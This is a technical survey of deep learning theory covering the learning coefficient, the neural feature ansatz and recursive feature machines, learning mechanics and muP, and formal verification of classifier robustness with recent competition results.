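For a single weight with the loss ½hw², the settings with loss at most ε lie within √(2ε/h) of zero. Their range shrinks like ε^½, so λ = ½ for any curvature h. If d weights all affect the loss this way, λ = d/2. For the loss w⁴, which is much flatter near zero, λ = ¼. The unit a·ReLU(wx) with the loss ½(aw − 6)² has two weights, but moving along the valley aw = 6 leaves the loss unchanged. Only one direction changes the loss, so λ = ½, both at w = 2 and at w = 200. The quantity 2λ therefore acts as an effective number of parameters. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*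 (2026) reports a proof by Lau and colleagues that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of the parameters near the minimum.

The coefficient λ is also related to description length. Specifying a region of volume V takes about log₂(1/V) bits, so each time we halve the permitted loss ε, the description grows by about λ bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) develops this connection for transformers.

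In Bayesian learning, where data make some parameter settings more probable than others, λ determines which of several solutions wins. With n training examples, the most probable region is roughly the one with the smallest value of

n × (training loss) + λ·ln n

Among solutions with equal loss, the one with the smallest λ is therefore the most probable, as *Patterning* (2026) notes. Suppose that a simple solution has λ = 10 and a complex one has λ = 60 but a training loss 0.01 lower. The simple solution is more probable up to about 55,000 examples, and the complex one after that. Such switches interest researchers who study sudden changes during training, such as grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later generalizes. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, which may not follow the Bayesian rule.

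Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights w* and repeatedly take small gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty pulls the weights back toward w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the sampling favors a low loss. If the loss is quadratic in d directions and the pull is weak, the noise raises the average loss by about d/(2nβ), and the formula gives d/2, as it should.

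The pull must be weak enough for the samples to cover the whole minimum but strong enough to keep them from reaching neighboring ones, according to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the coefficient to follow how small transformers develop during training. The penalty also depends on distances between weights, so rescaling a unit can change the estimate even though it can't change λ.

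The estimates are hard to check. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the sampler needed separate tuning for each experiment to remain stable, and its step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* notes that the sampler can take many passes through the data to settle, and proposes a measure of local volume that needs less computation and only a few samples.

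*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, and that errors are hard to detect without known values for comparison. It studies exact computation, which avoids sampling, for models with two parameters.

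## Which input features a classifier relies on

A classifier can score well on test data by relying on the wrong features. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) mentions networks that used surgical markings on the skin to predict whether a lesion was malignant. Such a network may fail on patients without markings, and its test accuracy will not reveal this if the test images have the same markings.

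Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that a trained network's weights show which inputs it relies on, because the inputs that most affect the output have the largest weights leading out of them. They call this the neural feature ansatz (an educated guess about the form of a solution). A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in 2024. The ansatz is often close to correct but can fail badly. A 2025 theorem replaces it with an exact equation, but using the equation requires more information. The ansatz is also part of the evidence in a wider dispute over whether deep learning can have a scientific theory.

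### Two matrices that should match

If a layer's weight matrix W has one row for each unit and one column for each input, then WᵀW has one row and one column for each input. Its diagonal entry for an input is the sum of the squares of the weights leading out of that input. Its entry for a pair of inputs is the sum, over all units, of the product of the two inputs' weights at that unit.

The other matrix describes how sensitive the function is. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output f changes with each input, starting from the example x. Its outer product, ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, is the table of products of every pair of entries in that list. Averaging these tables over n examples gives the average gradient outer product:

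G = [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(x_n)∇f(x_n)ᵀ] / n

Each diagonal entry of G is the output's mean squared sensitivity to one input. The leading eigenvector of G is the input direction in which a small change has the largest mean squared effect on the output. For a deeper layer, G is computed from the gradient with respect to that layer's input.

According to the ansatz, after training,

WᵀW ≈ c·Gˢ

for some positive constant c and some power s. The 2022 paper uses s = 1, and later work often uses ½. Raising G to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power.

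For example, the network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + 0·x₂) has two inputs, but only x₁ affects its output. Its weight matrix W is (2, 0), so WᵀW has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). The gradient is (6, 0) when x₁ is positive and (0, 0) when it is negative. If x₁ is positive in half the examples and negative in the rest, then G, the average outer product of the gradient with itself, has rows (18, 0) and (0, 0). The two matrices are proportional, and both show that the output does not depend on x₂.

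Adding a second hidden unit with incoming weights (0, 5) and an outgoing weight of zero leaves the output and G unchanged. But WᵀW now has rows (4, 0) and (0, 25), so judging by WᵀW, x₂ would wrongly appear to matter more. Rescaling individual hidden units can also break the match between WᵀW and G, because WᵀW depends on how the weights express the function, while G depends only on the function and its inputs. The ansatz can hold only because training tends to avoid such misleading weights. For instance, weight decay would shrink the added unit's weights to zero.

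### How closely they match in practice

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units on 121 tabular classification tasks. They started the first layer's weights near zero and computed WᵀW using only the change in each layer's weights since the start of training. The median correlation between WᵀW and G was above 0.85.

They also trained networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For the first layer, the correlation was 0.993 for detecting a five o'clock shadow, 0.970 for neckties, 0.998 for smiles and 0.991 for rosy cheeks. The correlation was lower in deeper layers. In a network with 64 units per layer, trained to detect rosy cheeks, it was 0.99 in the first layer and at least 0.78 in the others. The *Science* paper extended the tests to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

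The two matrices can be similar before any training, so a high correlation between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for proportional matrices, in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*. In a network with five linear layers, the similarity was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterward.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, made a more informative comparison by writing G as WᵀKW, where K is the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's output instead of its input. If K were a multiple of the identity matrix, G would automatically be proportional to WᵀW, and the ansatz would hold. They trained a network on five inputs arranged in a ring to compute the sum of the products of neighboring inputs. K was far from the identity, yet the similarity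 between WᵀW and G was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the similarity fell to 0.53. Training had therefore aligned the layer's weights with the directions to which the network's output was sensitive.

They attribute this alignment to gradient descent, because each step changes the weights along those directions. The change in the weights since initialization therefore fits the ansatz better than the weights themselves, especially early in training. Someone who has only the final weights of a network with large random starting weights will see those directions less clearly.

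### Finding spurious features

For an image classifier, one can display the diagonal of the first layer's WᵀW as a picture in which each pixel is brighter the larger its outgoing weights are. This takes little computation and no test images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used these pictures to look for spurious features, patterns that correlate with the label but do not cause it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 1,000 96-by-96-pixel photographs of planes and trucks. They added a small star to the upper left corner of each photograph, gold for trucks and black for planes. A picture of the network's weights showed that it relied only on the star. In another experiment, they joined CIFAR-10 photographs to handwritten digits that revealed the label, and the network relied mainly on the digits.

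The most convincing case was a flaw that the researchers had not planted. A network trained on 40,000 CelebA photographs to recognize lipstick was correct on 90.79% of test images, which did not reveal a problem, but the picture of its weights highlighted the eyes. To check this, the researchers replaced the lips in every test image with one person's lips, and accuracy fell by only 3.66 points. Replacing the eyes instead lowered it by 27.22 points.

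Selecting inputs in this way can also improve a classifier. On several CelebA tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a new network on only the 2% of pixel values with the largest diagonal entries (553 of 27,648), and accuracy consistently rose.

The method has limits as an audit. It worked on these images partly because the star was always in the same corner and the faces were aligned. If the relevant object can appear anywhere, a map of important pixels is not very informative. A convolutional network applies the same first-layer weights at every position, so those weights can show which small patterns matter but not where. Anyone with typical inputs, even unlabeled ones, can also compute G directly by running the network, without relying on the ansatz.

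### Learning features without a neural network

G can be computed for any differentiable predictor, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to improve kernel machines, an older type of model. A kernel machine compares a new input x with each training example z and combines the training labels according to how similar the two are. They measured similarity by

K(x, z) = exp(−γ·√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

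where γ is a constant and the matrix M determines how much each input counts. Their algorithm, the recursive feature machine, has three steps:

1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all inputs count equally, and fit the kernel machine.
2. Compute G for the fitted predictor and use it as the new M.
3. Fit the kernel machine again, and repeat from step 2 a few times.

If G has rows (18, 0) and (0, 0), as in the two-input example, differences in x₂ no longer affect the kernel machine's predictions. The table gives results on the 121 tabular tasks. Its last column is the share of tasks on which a method reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy.

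| Method | Average accuracy | Close to the best |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% | 85.96% |
| Same kernel, with M fixed | 83.76% | 74.38% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.60% |
| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.72% |

The recursive feature machine took 40 minutes for all the tasks, compared with five hours for the neural networks. On 12 CelebA tasks, the leading eigenvector of its learned feature matrix M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of a trained network's first-layer matrix. The recursive feature machine is a kernel machine and has no layers, so the important directions seem to come mostly from the data and the task rather than the network's architecture.

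Researchers have since applied the method to tabular prediction and to monitoring and steering AI models, according to *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026). *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses the leading eigenvectors of G as "concept vectors", directions that correspond to concepts. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that the linear version of the method generalizes a classical algorithm for finding sparse solutions.

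### What is proved, and where the ansatz fails

The simplest proof covers a network trained on a single example x, where only the first layer is trained and its weight matrix W starts at zero. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of x to every row of W, so WᵀW is always a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the rows of W, so it is also a multiple of x, and its outer product with itself is a multiple of xxᵀ. The two matrices are therefore equal up to a scale factor.

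With several examples, this argument works for only one step, because the gradients then start to differ between examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove the ansatz for some two-layer linear networks, and for ReLU networks of any depth if the later layers are random and infinitely wide. None of these cases is an ordinary trained classifier. In an account from UC San Diego, co-author Mikhail Belkin said only that the mechanism explains "at least some" of how networks pay selective attention.

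Tansley and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear networks, which have no nonlinear units. If the L layers start out balanced, meaning that adjacent weight matrices satisfy a matching condition, then under gradient flow the first layer satisfies WᵀW = G^(1/L) exactly throughout training. With weight decay, the layers need not start balanced, and the difference between the two sides of the equation shrinks exponentially.

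The power 1/L affects how important an input looks in the weights. Suppose a linear network has two outputs, 16x₁ and x₂. The diagonal of G is (256, 1). In a balanced two-layer network the diagonal of WᵀW is (16, 1), and in a four-layer network it is (4, 1). Both rank the inputs correctly, but x₁ looks less important in the deeper network, even though both networks compute the same function.

For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give the counterexample f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). A network with two hidden units can compute this with W, and therefore WᵀW, equal to the identity matrix. If each combination of signs is equally likely, G has rows (½, ¼) and (¼, ½), and no power of G is proportional to the identity. Yet the cosine similarity between WᵀW and G is 0.89. A correlation that high in an experiment would usually count as support for the ansatz, but it can't establish that the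 relation is exact, since it also occurs here, where the relation fails. The diagonals of both matrices still correctly show that the two inputs matter equally.

The ansatz concerns which inputs a classifier uses, so even a perfect match between the two matrices would not reveal its test error. Adding a constant to the classifier's score moves the decision boundary without changing any gradient, so it can greatly reduce accuracy while leaving both matrices unchanged.

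### The features-at-convergence theorem

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replace the guess with an equation they can prove. It applies to any weight matrix that the network uses only to multiply a layer's input, provided that training uses weight decay and has converged:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ))·[∇ℓ₁·h₁ᵀ + … + ∇ℓ_n·h_nᵀ]

This formula has no exponent to choose. Here h_i is the layer's input on training example i, ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to h_i, and λ is the weight decay strength.

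The proof starts from the fact that, at convergence, the pull of weight decay on W exactly cancels the pull of the training examples. Multiplying both sides of the resulting equation for W by Wᵀ gives the equation above. We can check it by hand for a single weight w and one training example with input 1 and target 6. If the loss is ½(w − 6)² and λ = 0.5, training converges to w = 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is then w(w − 6) = −8, and −(−8 × 1)/0.5 = 16, which is w².

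Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At convergence, their equation generally matched the weights more closely than the ansatz did. They also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. The correct output is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). There, a small change in x₃ or x₄ alone has no effect on the output, so G involves almost only x₁ and x₂. But the network also has to fit the rare inputs, and the term x₃x₄ requires much larger weights. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and G was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for their equation.

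This failure of the ansatz is encouraging for someone who wants to audit a classifier from its weights. Measuring sensitivity on typical inputs would suggest that x₃ and x₄ hardly matter, but the weights show that they matter a great deal, which would become important if the inputs changed.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also explain why the ansatz usually works. For a common family of kernels, both matrices are sums over pairs of training examples and differ only in how they weight each pair. In a test on modular arithmetic, the two weightings were nearly proportional. Replacing G with their more rigorous equation in the recursive feature machine raised average accuracy on tabular data only slightly, from 85.10% to 85.22%.

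The theorem is less useful than the ansatz for reading an unfamiliar network. Evaluating its right-hand side requires the training examples, their labels and the strength of the weight decay, while the ansatz needs at most some typical inputs. The match is also poor for most of training and improves sharply only near the end. Because the equation holds wherever training converges, both good and bad classifiers can satisfy it.

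### Can there be a theory of deep learning?

The ansatz began as a pattern in measurements, and theorists have only partly explained it. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning will develop from regularities like this one. They call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact" but note that it often predicts the leading eigenvectors of the first layer's matrix very accurately. The two groups overlap, since Boix-Adserà co-wrote their paper and Simon co-wrote the one on features at convergence.

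They name the expected theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branches of mechanics in physics. It would describe training, final weights and performance through aggregate quantities, much as physics describes a gas by its pressure and temperature without following each molecule. It would aim for accurate predictions of average behavior, not worst-case guarantees. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

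- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Deep linear networks, for example, learn the strongest patterns in their data first.
- Very large networks are easier to analyze. As the width goes to infinity, a network's hidden features either stay almost fixed during training or adapt to the data, depending on how one scales its output.
- Some aggregate measurements follow simple laws. Test loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network.
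- Theory can separate the effects of different training settings. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size, for instance, often leaves the course of training nearly unchanged.
- Different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

Scaling laws are the best-known success, but they predict performance without using the weights. No one can yet reliably derive their exponents from the data and architecture.

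Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics complain that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that other sciences took decades to mature. Other critics think language models are too complicated for a theory built from first principles. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining a whole model will take a long time, but they say theories of individual parts are already useful. They also disagree with those who want a theory of data instead, saying that we need both. Even if AI systems might work out the theory before people do, Simon and colleagues want one that people can understand, because people will have to oversee those systems.

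Critics think some theory could plausibly emerge but doubt that it will be broad or useful. They say that learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that engineers who build language models rarely use it. Because the theory has been applied so little to the largest models, some suspect that the important structure lies in the data. That seems too strong, because what a network learns from given data also depends on its architecture and training.

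A more serious objection here is that learning mechanics does not try to work out the algorithm inside any particular network, so it can't serve as a rigorous audit. Simon and colleagues largely accept that finding such algorithms is the job of mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers individual networks. They compare that field to biology and their own program to physics. The lipstick example shows that an aggregate law can still reveal which inputs a particular classifier uses, but not what it does with them.

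### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Critics and supporters agree that the program's clearest practical success is a rule called the maximal update parameterization, or muP. Engineers must choose a learning rate and other settings before training, and trying many values on a very large model is too expensive. They would like to reuse settings that work well on a small model, but the best learning rate usually changes with the model's width.

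Suppose a simplified last layer outputs a₁h₁ + … + a_d h_d, where d is the width and each hidden value h_j is close to 1. A training step with learning rate η changes each a_j by an amount proportional to η, and these changes add up across all d units. A learning rate that works well at width 100 therefore changes the output ten times too much at width 1,000, and dividing the rate by the width corrects this.

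The theory behind muP extends this reasoning to the whole network. Each setting is a constant multiplied by a power of the width, for example η = η₀·dᶜ, and the aim is to find which powers keep training stable as the width grows. Under every choice that avoids both explosive and trivial behavior, the hidden features either freeze or continue to adapt to the data. muP is the choice that lets them adapt. Engineers can then tune η₀ on a small model and use the same value on a large one.

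Simon and colleagues reproduce a test of this on transformers trained on the WikiText-2 text dataset. With standard scaling, the best learning rate fell as the models became wider, but with muP it stayed nearly constant. Later work has extended the approach to depth. The theory describes the limit of infinite width, so it still does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths. Critics add that engineers could have found the rule by experiment or from a toy calculation like the one above.

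muP makes it cheaper to train a good classifier, but it does not help anyone read one. The rule involves widths, learning rates and the scale of the starting weights, and none of the weights that training produces. Two networks trained with it can differ completely in accuracy and robustness.

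## Proving that a small change of input cannot change the label

Programs called verifiers can already prove one kind of property, local robustness, from a network's weights. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if no change to that input below a stated size alters the label. Verifiers prove this by computing limits on the network's scores. They work best on networks trained for verification, but that training lowers ordinary accuracy.

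### What a robustness certificate states

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with

‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the largest change in any single coordinate. For a photograph, δ = 2/255 lets every color value change by up to two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a difference people can hardly see. Ordinary training can produce networks that fail this test, as the theorems on margins showed.

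Trying all the permitted changes is hopeless. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values, and with five permitted levels for each there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered versions. A verifier instead looks for the smallest lead that the correct label y can have over another label j:

smallest value of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) over all permitted x′

The margin over another label is the original label's score minus that label's score. If the minimum margin across all permitted input changes is positive for every other label, no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. A complete verifier computes this minimum exactly, given enough time. An incomplete verifier is faster but computes only a lower bound on it. The answer is still proven not to change if that bound is positive for every other label, but a negative bound leaves open whether it can.

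Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no small change to the image can change the label. The definition requires correct labels because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust. Researchers also measure accuracy under attack by searching for a small change to each image that makes the label wrong. Finding one disproves robustness, but the search can miss changes that exist, so the true share of correct and robust labels lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

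### Pushing bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, starts with the lowest and highest permitted values of each input. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. To find the highest, it does the reverse. Because ReLU never decreases as its input increases, the method applies it to both bounds and uses the results as the input range for the next layer.

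The resulting limits are always valid but can be much too wide. Take two identical units with opposite outgoing weights and a constant:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

Suppose a network has two units that each output x, and it subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and adds 0.1. The result is 0.1 for every x. We want to prove that it is positive when x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so each unit's output lies in that range too. Interval arithmetic doesn't track that both units receive the same x, so it allows the first to output 0.5 while the second outputs 0.7. This gives bounds of −0.1 and 0.3 on the network's output, and the proof fails because the lower bound is negative.

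Linear relaxation avoids this by recording how each unit's output depends on x. Here x is always positive, so ReLU(x) is exactly x, and the method computes the output without slack as x − x + 0.1 = 0.1.

It is harder if the range includes zero, because a unit can then be either on or off. For x between −0.6 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives −0.5 to 0.7. A linear relaxation encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

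0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.3

If we use the lower line for the first unit and the upper line for the second, the output is at least 0.5x − (0.5x + 0.3) + 0.1 = −0.2. This limit is better than −0.5 but still doesn't prove that the label cannot change. The lower line can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a slope of 0 or 1 would give a limit of −0.5 again. Leading verifiers therefore adjust these slopes by gradient ascent to make the limit as high as they can.

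Splitting the proof into two cases removes the remaining slack. If x is at least 0, both units are on and the output is x − x + 0.1 = 0.1. If x is at most 0, both are off and the output is again 0.1. The two cases cover the whole range, which completes the proof.

In a larger network, a verifier splits on one undecided unit, recomputes the limits in both cases, drops any case it has proved, and splits the others further. This is called branch and bound. With n undecided units there could be 2ⁿ cases, but fixing one unit often settles others, as it did here.

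### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether any input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies other linear constraints, such as those that define a wrong label. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed input, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

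The proof turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has n clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" is 1 − C, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

For each clause in the puzzle, the network computes 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. It adds up these results, so it can output n, the number of clauses, only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

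The original proof had a gap. It needs each input x to be exactly 0 or 1, and Katz and colleagues tried to exclude the values in between by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and a small number ε. But at x = 0.5 the sum is 0, which meets this requirement. Requiring ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) to equal ½ works, since only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy it. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness result to networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

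Nonlinear units make verification hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that without them, a network computes a linear function plus a constant, and verification becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. The number of inputs also matters. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows that, in the worst case, essentially no method scales better with the number of inputs than brute-force enumeration.

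We can't predict from this how long it will take to verify a particular trained network. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which gives about 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. But after the verifier had split on about 10% of the units, the tightened limits often determined whether each of the others was on or off. The verifier needed 58,914 splits and about five hours to prove that one network advises "strong right" whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left.

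The theorem also gives no reason to expect that trained networks are easy to verify. Researchers would like to find a condition that trained networks satisfy and that makes verification fast, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* says it is unclear what a natural condition would be. Random noise in the weights does not seem to be enough, judging by the title of *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026). More generally, cryptographic results show that a network's weights can contain properties that nobody can feasibly find.

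Weight symmetries don't change whether a network is robust, but how hard it is to prove robustness depends on how the weights express the function. The constant function 0.1 needs no proof when we write it as 0.1, but interval arithmetic fails on it when we add two units that cancel. A tool called ReluSplitter deliberately makes verification harder without changing the function, by rewriting a network so that units that were always on or always off within the permitted range now switch between the two.

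### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the most recent comparison of verifiers, held in July 2026. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

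For comparison, a deliberately simple entry that used linear relaxations without splitting found 544 proofs. It also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting does not explain the whole difference.

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has improved greatly. In 2017, Katz and colleagues took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one property on 41 of the 45 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each combination.

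The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. Some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change, though, so size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters were harder. The organizers had removed images that were easy to prove or to attack, and α,β-CROWN found proofs for 123 of the remaining 200, with a permitted change of 1/255 and 100 seconds per image. On traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, no tool proved any property, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases.

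The table shows certified accuracy for networks trained to be easier to verify. The first four rows come from Ladner and colleagues. The last row is an average over six networks from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
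|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

The wider CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy at 2/255 than the narrower one, but it may not be less robust. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If all the undecided images were robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%. Computation time therefore limits what we can learn from the weights, even for networks designed to be easy to verify.

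### Training networks that are easy to verify

Adversarial training alters each training image to fool the network, then teaches the network to label the altered image correctly. This makes later attacks less successful, but it doesn't make the network's robustness easier to prove. De Palma compared an adversarially trained network with one trained for verification, using the same seven-layer design for both and a permitted change of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

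| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| For verification | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images, with a time limit of 600 seconds per image. The adversarially trained network may well be the more robust one, since it did better under attack, but we can prove it robust on only 1.2% of those images.

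Certified training closes most of this gap by computing the loss from the worst scores that the bounds allow. In the example with two cancelling units, let the outgoing weights be a and −a instead of 1 and −1. For x between 0.5 and 0.7, the lower limit from interval arithmetic is then

0.5a − 0.7a + 0.1 = 0.1 − 0.2a

Training to raise this limit will shrink a without changing the function. Once a is below 0.5, the limit is positive and the proof succeeds. Certified training can therefore favor weights that are easier to read among those that compute the same function.

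In real networks, however, training for narrow interval bounds also changes the function. It gives the network less freedom to fit the data, and early versions of the method lost a lot of accuracy. Surprisingly, the loose interval bounds worked better for training than tighter relaxations. De Palma attributes this to the smoothness of interval bounds, which makes them easier to optimize.

Newer methods mix the two kinds of training. One of them minimizes

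(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from the bounds)

Increasing α makes proofs easier but reduces accuracy. After training, the verifier can use branch and bound to prove what interval arithmetic can't. De Palma added another term that moves the network's hidden features closer to those of an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%.

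The remaining loss of accuracy is considerable. The wide residual network trained with SAM was correct on 98.4% of CIFAR-10 test images, although its different architecture explains part of the gap. De Palma's comparison holds the architecture fixed, and accuracy was still lower than with adversarial training, by 7 percentage points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255.

Another approach is to build the network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that its output never changes by more than its input does. If the top label's score then leads the runner-up's by more than √2·ε, no input change of length up to ε can change the label. Length here is Euclidean distance, not the largest change in any one coordinate. Checking the lead takes one run of the network and no branch and bound. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design to a billion parameters and improves certified accuracy on ImageNet over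 earlier work by 8% at ε = 1 and by 3% at ε = 36/255. This is probably the most practical approach for large networks, but it works only for architectures designed for it.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate is strongest when the stated region covers every input that matters. ACAS Xu comes close to this because its networks have only five inputs, and engineers can describe a whole class of dangerous encounters as ranges of distance, angle and speed. Earlier certification work relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any finite test can miss a fault. Katz and colleagues' verifier also found an input for which one network gave advice inconsistent with the lookup table it was meant to replace.

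For photographs, the region contains only tiny changes to one image, so a proof at 2/255 does not cover a rotated photograph or different lighting. It also does not show that the classifier uses sensible features. The lipstick classifier that relied on people's eyes could in principle be robust to small pixel changes on every test image.

Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if someone can describe them mathematically. One set of instances in the competition tests whether an indoor robot's classifier gives the same label when the robot's camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of these 100 instances, but the permitted movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimeter.

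Another set concerns classifiers that recognize, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Each sentence becomes a list of 30 numbers, and the permitted region is the smallest box that contains all the reworded versions of the sentence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes. A point in such a box may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write, so the result is informative only to the extent that the box matches the real variation in wording.

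Each proof covers only one image, so certified accuracy on future images has to be estimated from a labeled test set. Running the verifier on each new input would prove that the label is stable, but not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered the input, the wrong label may be the stable one. Proving average accuracy is a different problem, which researchers have so far solved only for some small networks whose algorithm they have worked out.

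Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may create a security risk by making users expect too much. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the research by arguing that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement in security-critical settings. The two positions are compatible, because this resistance may be necessary for such uses but not sufficient.

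The verifier may also be wrong. The competition deducted 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awarded for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN made one error, on instances designed to hide counterexamples. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer images, far more than the winner did. Nobody produced a counterexample to any of these proofs, but the designers of that test warn that it may not expose faulty verifiers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

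Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a proof assuming exact arithmetic need not hold for the deployed network.

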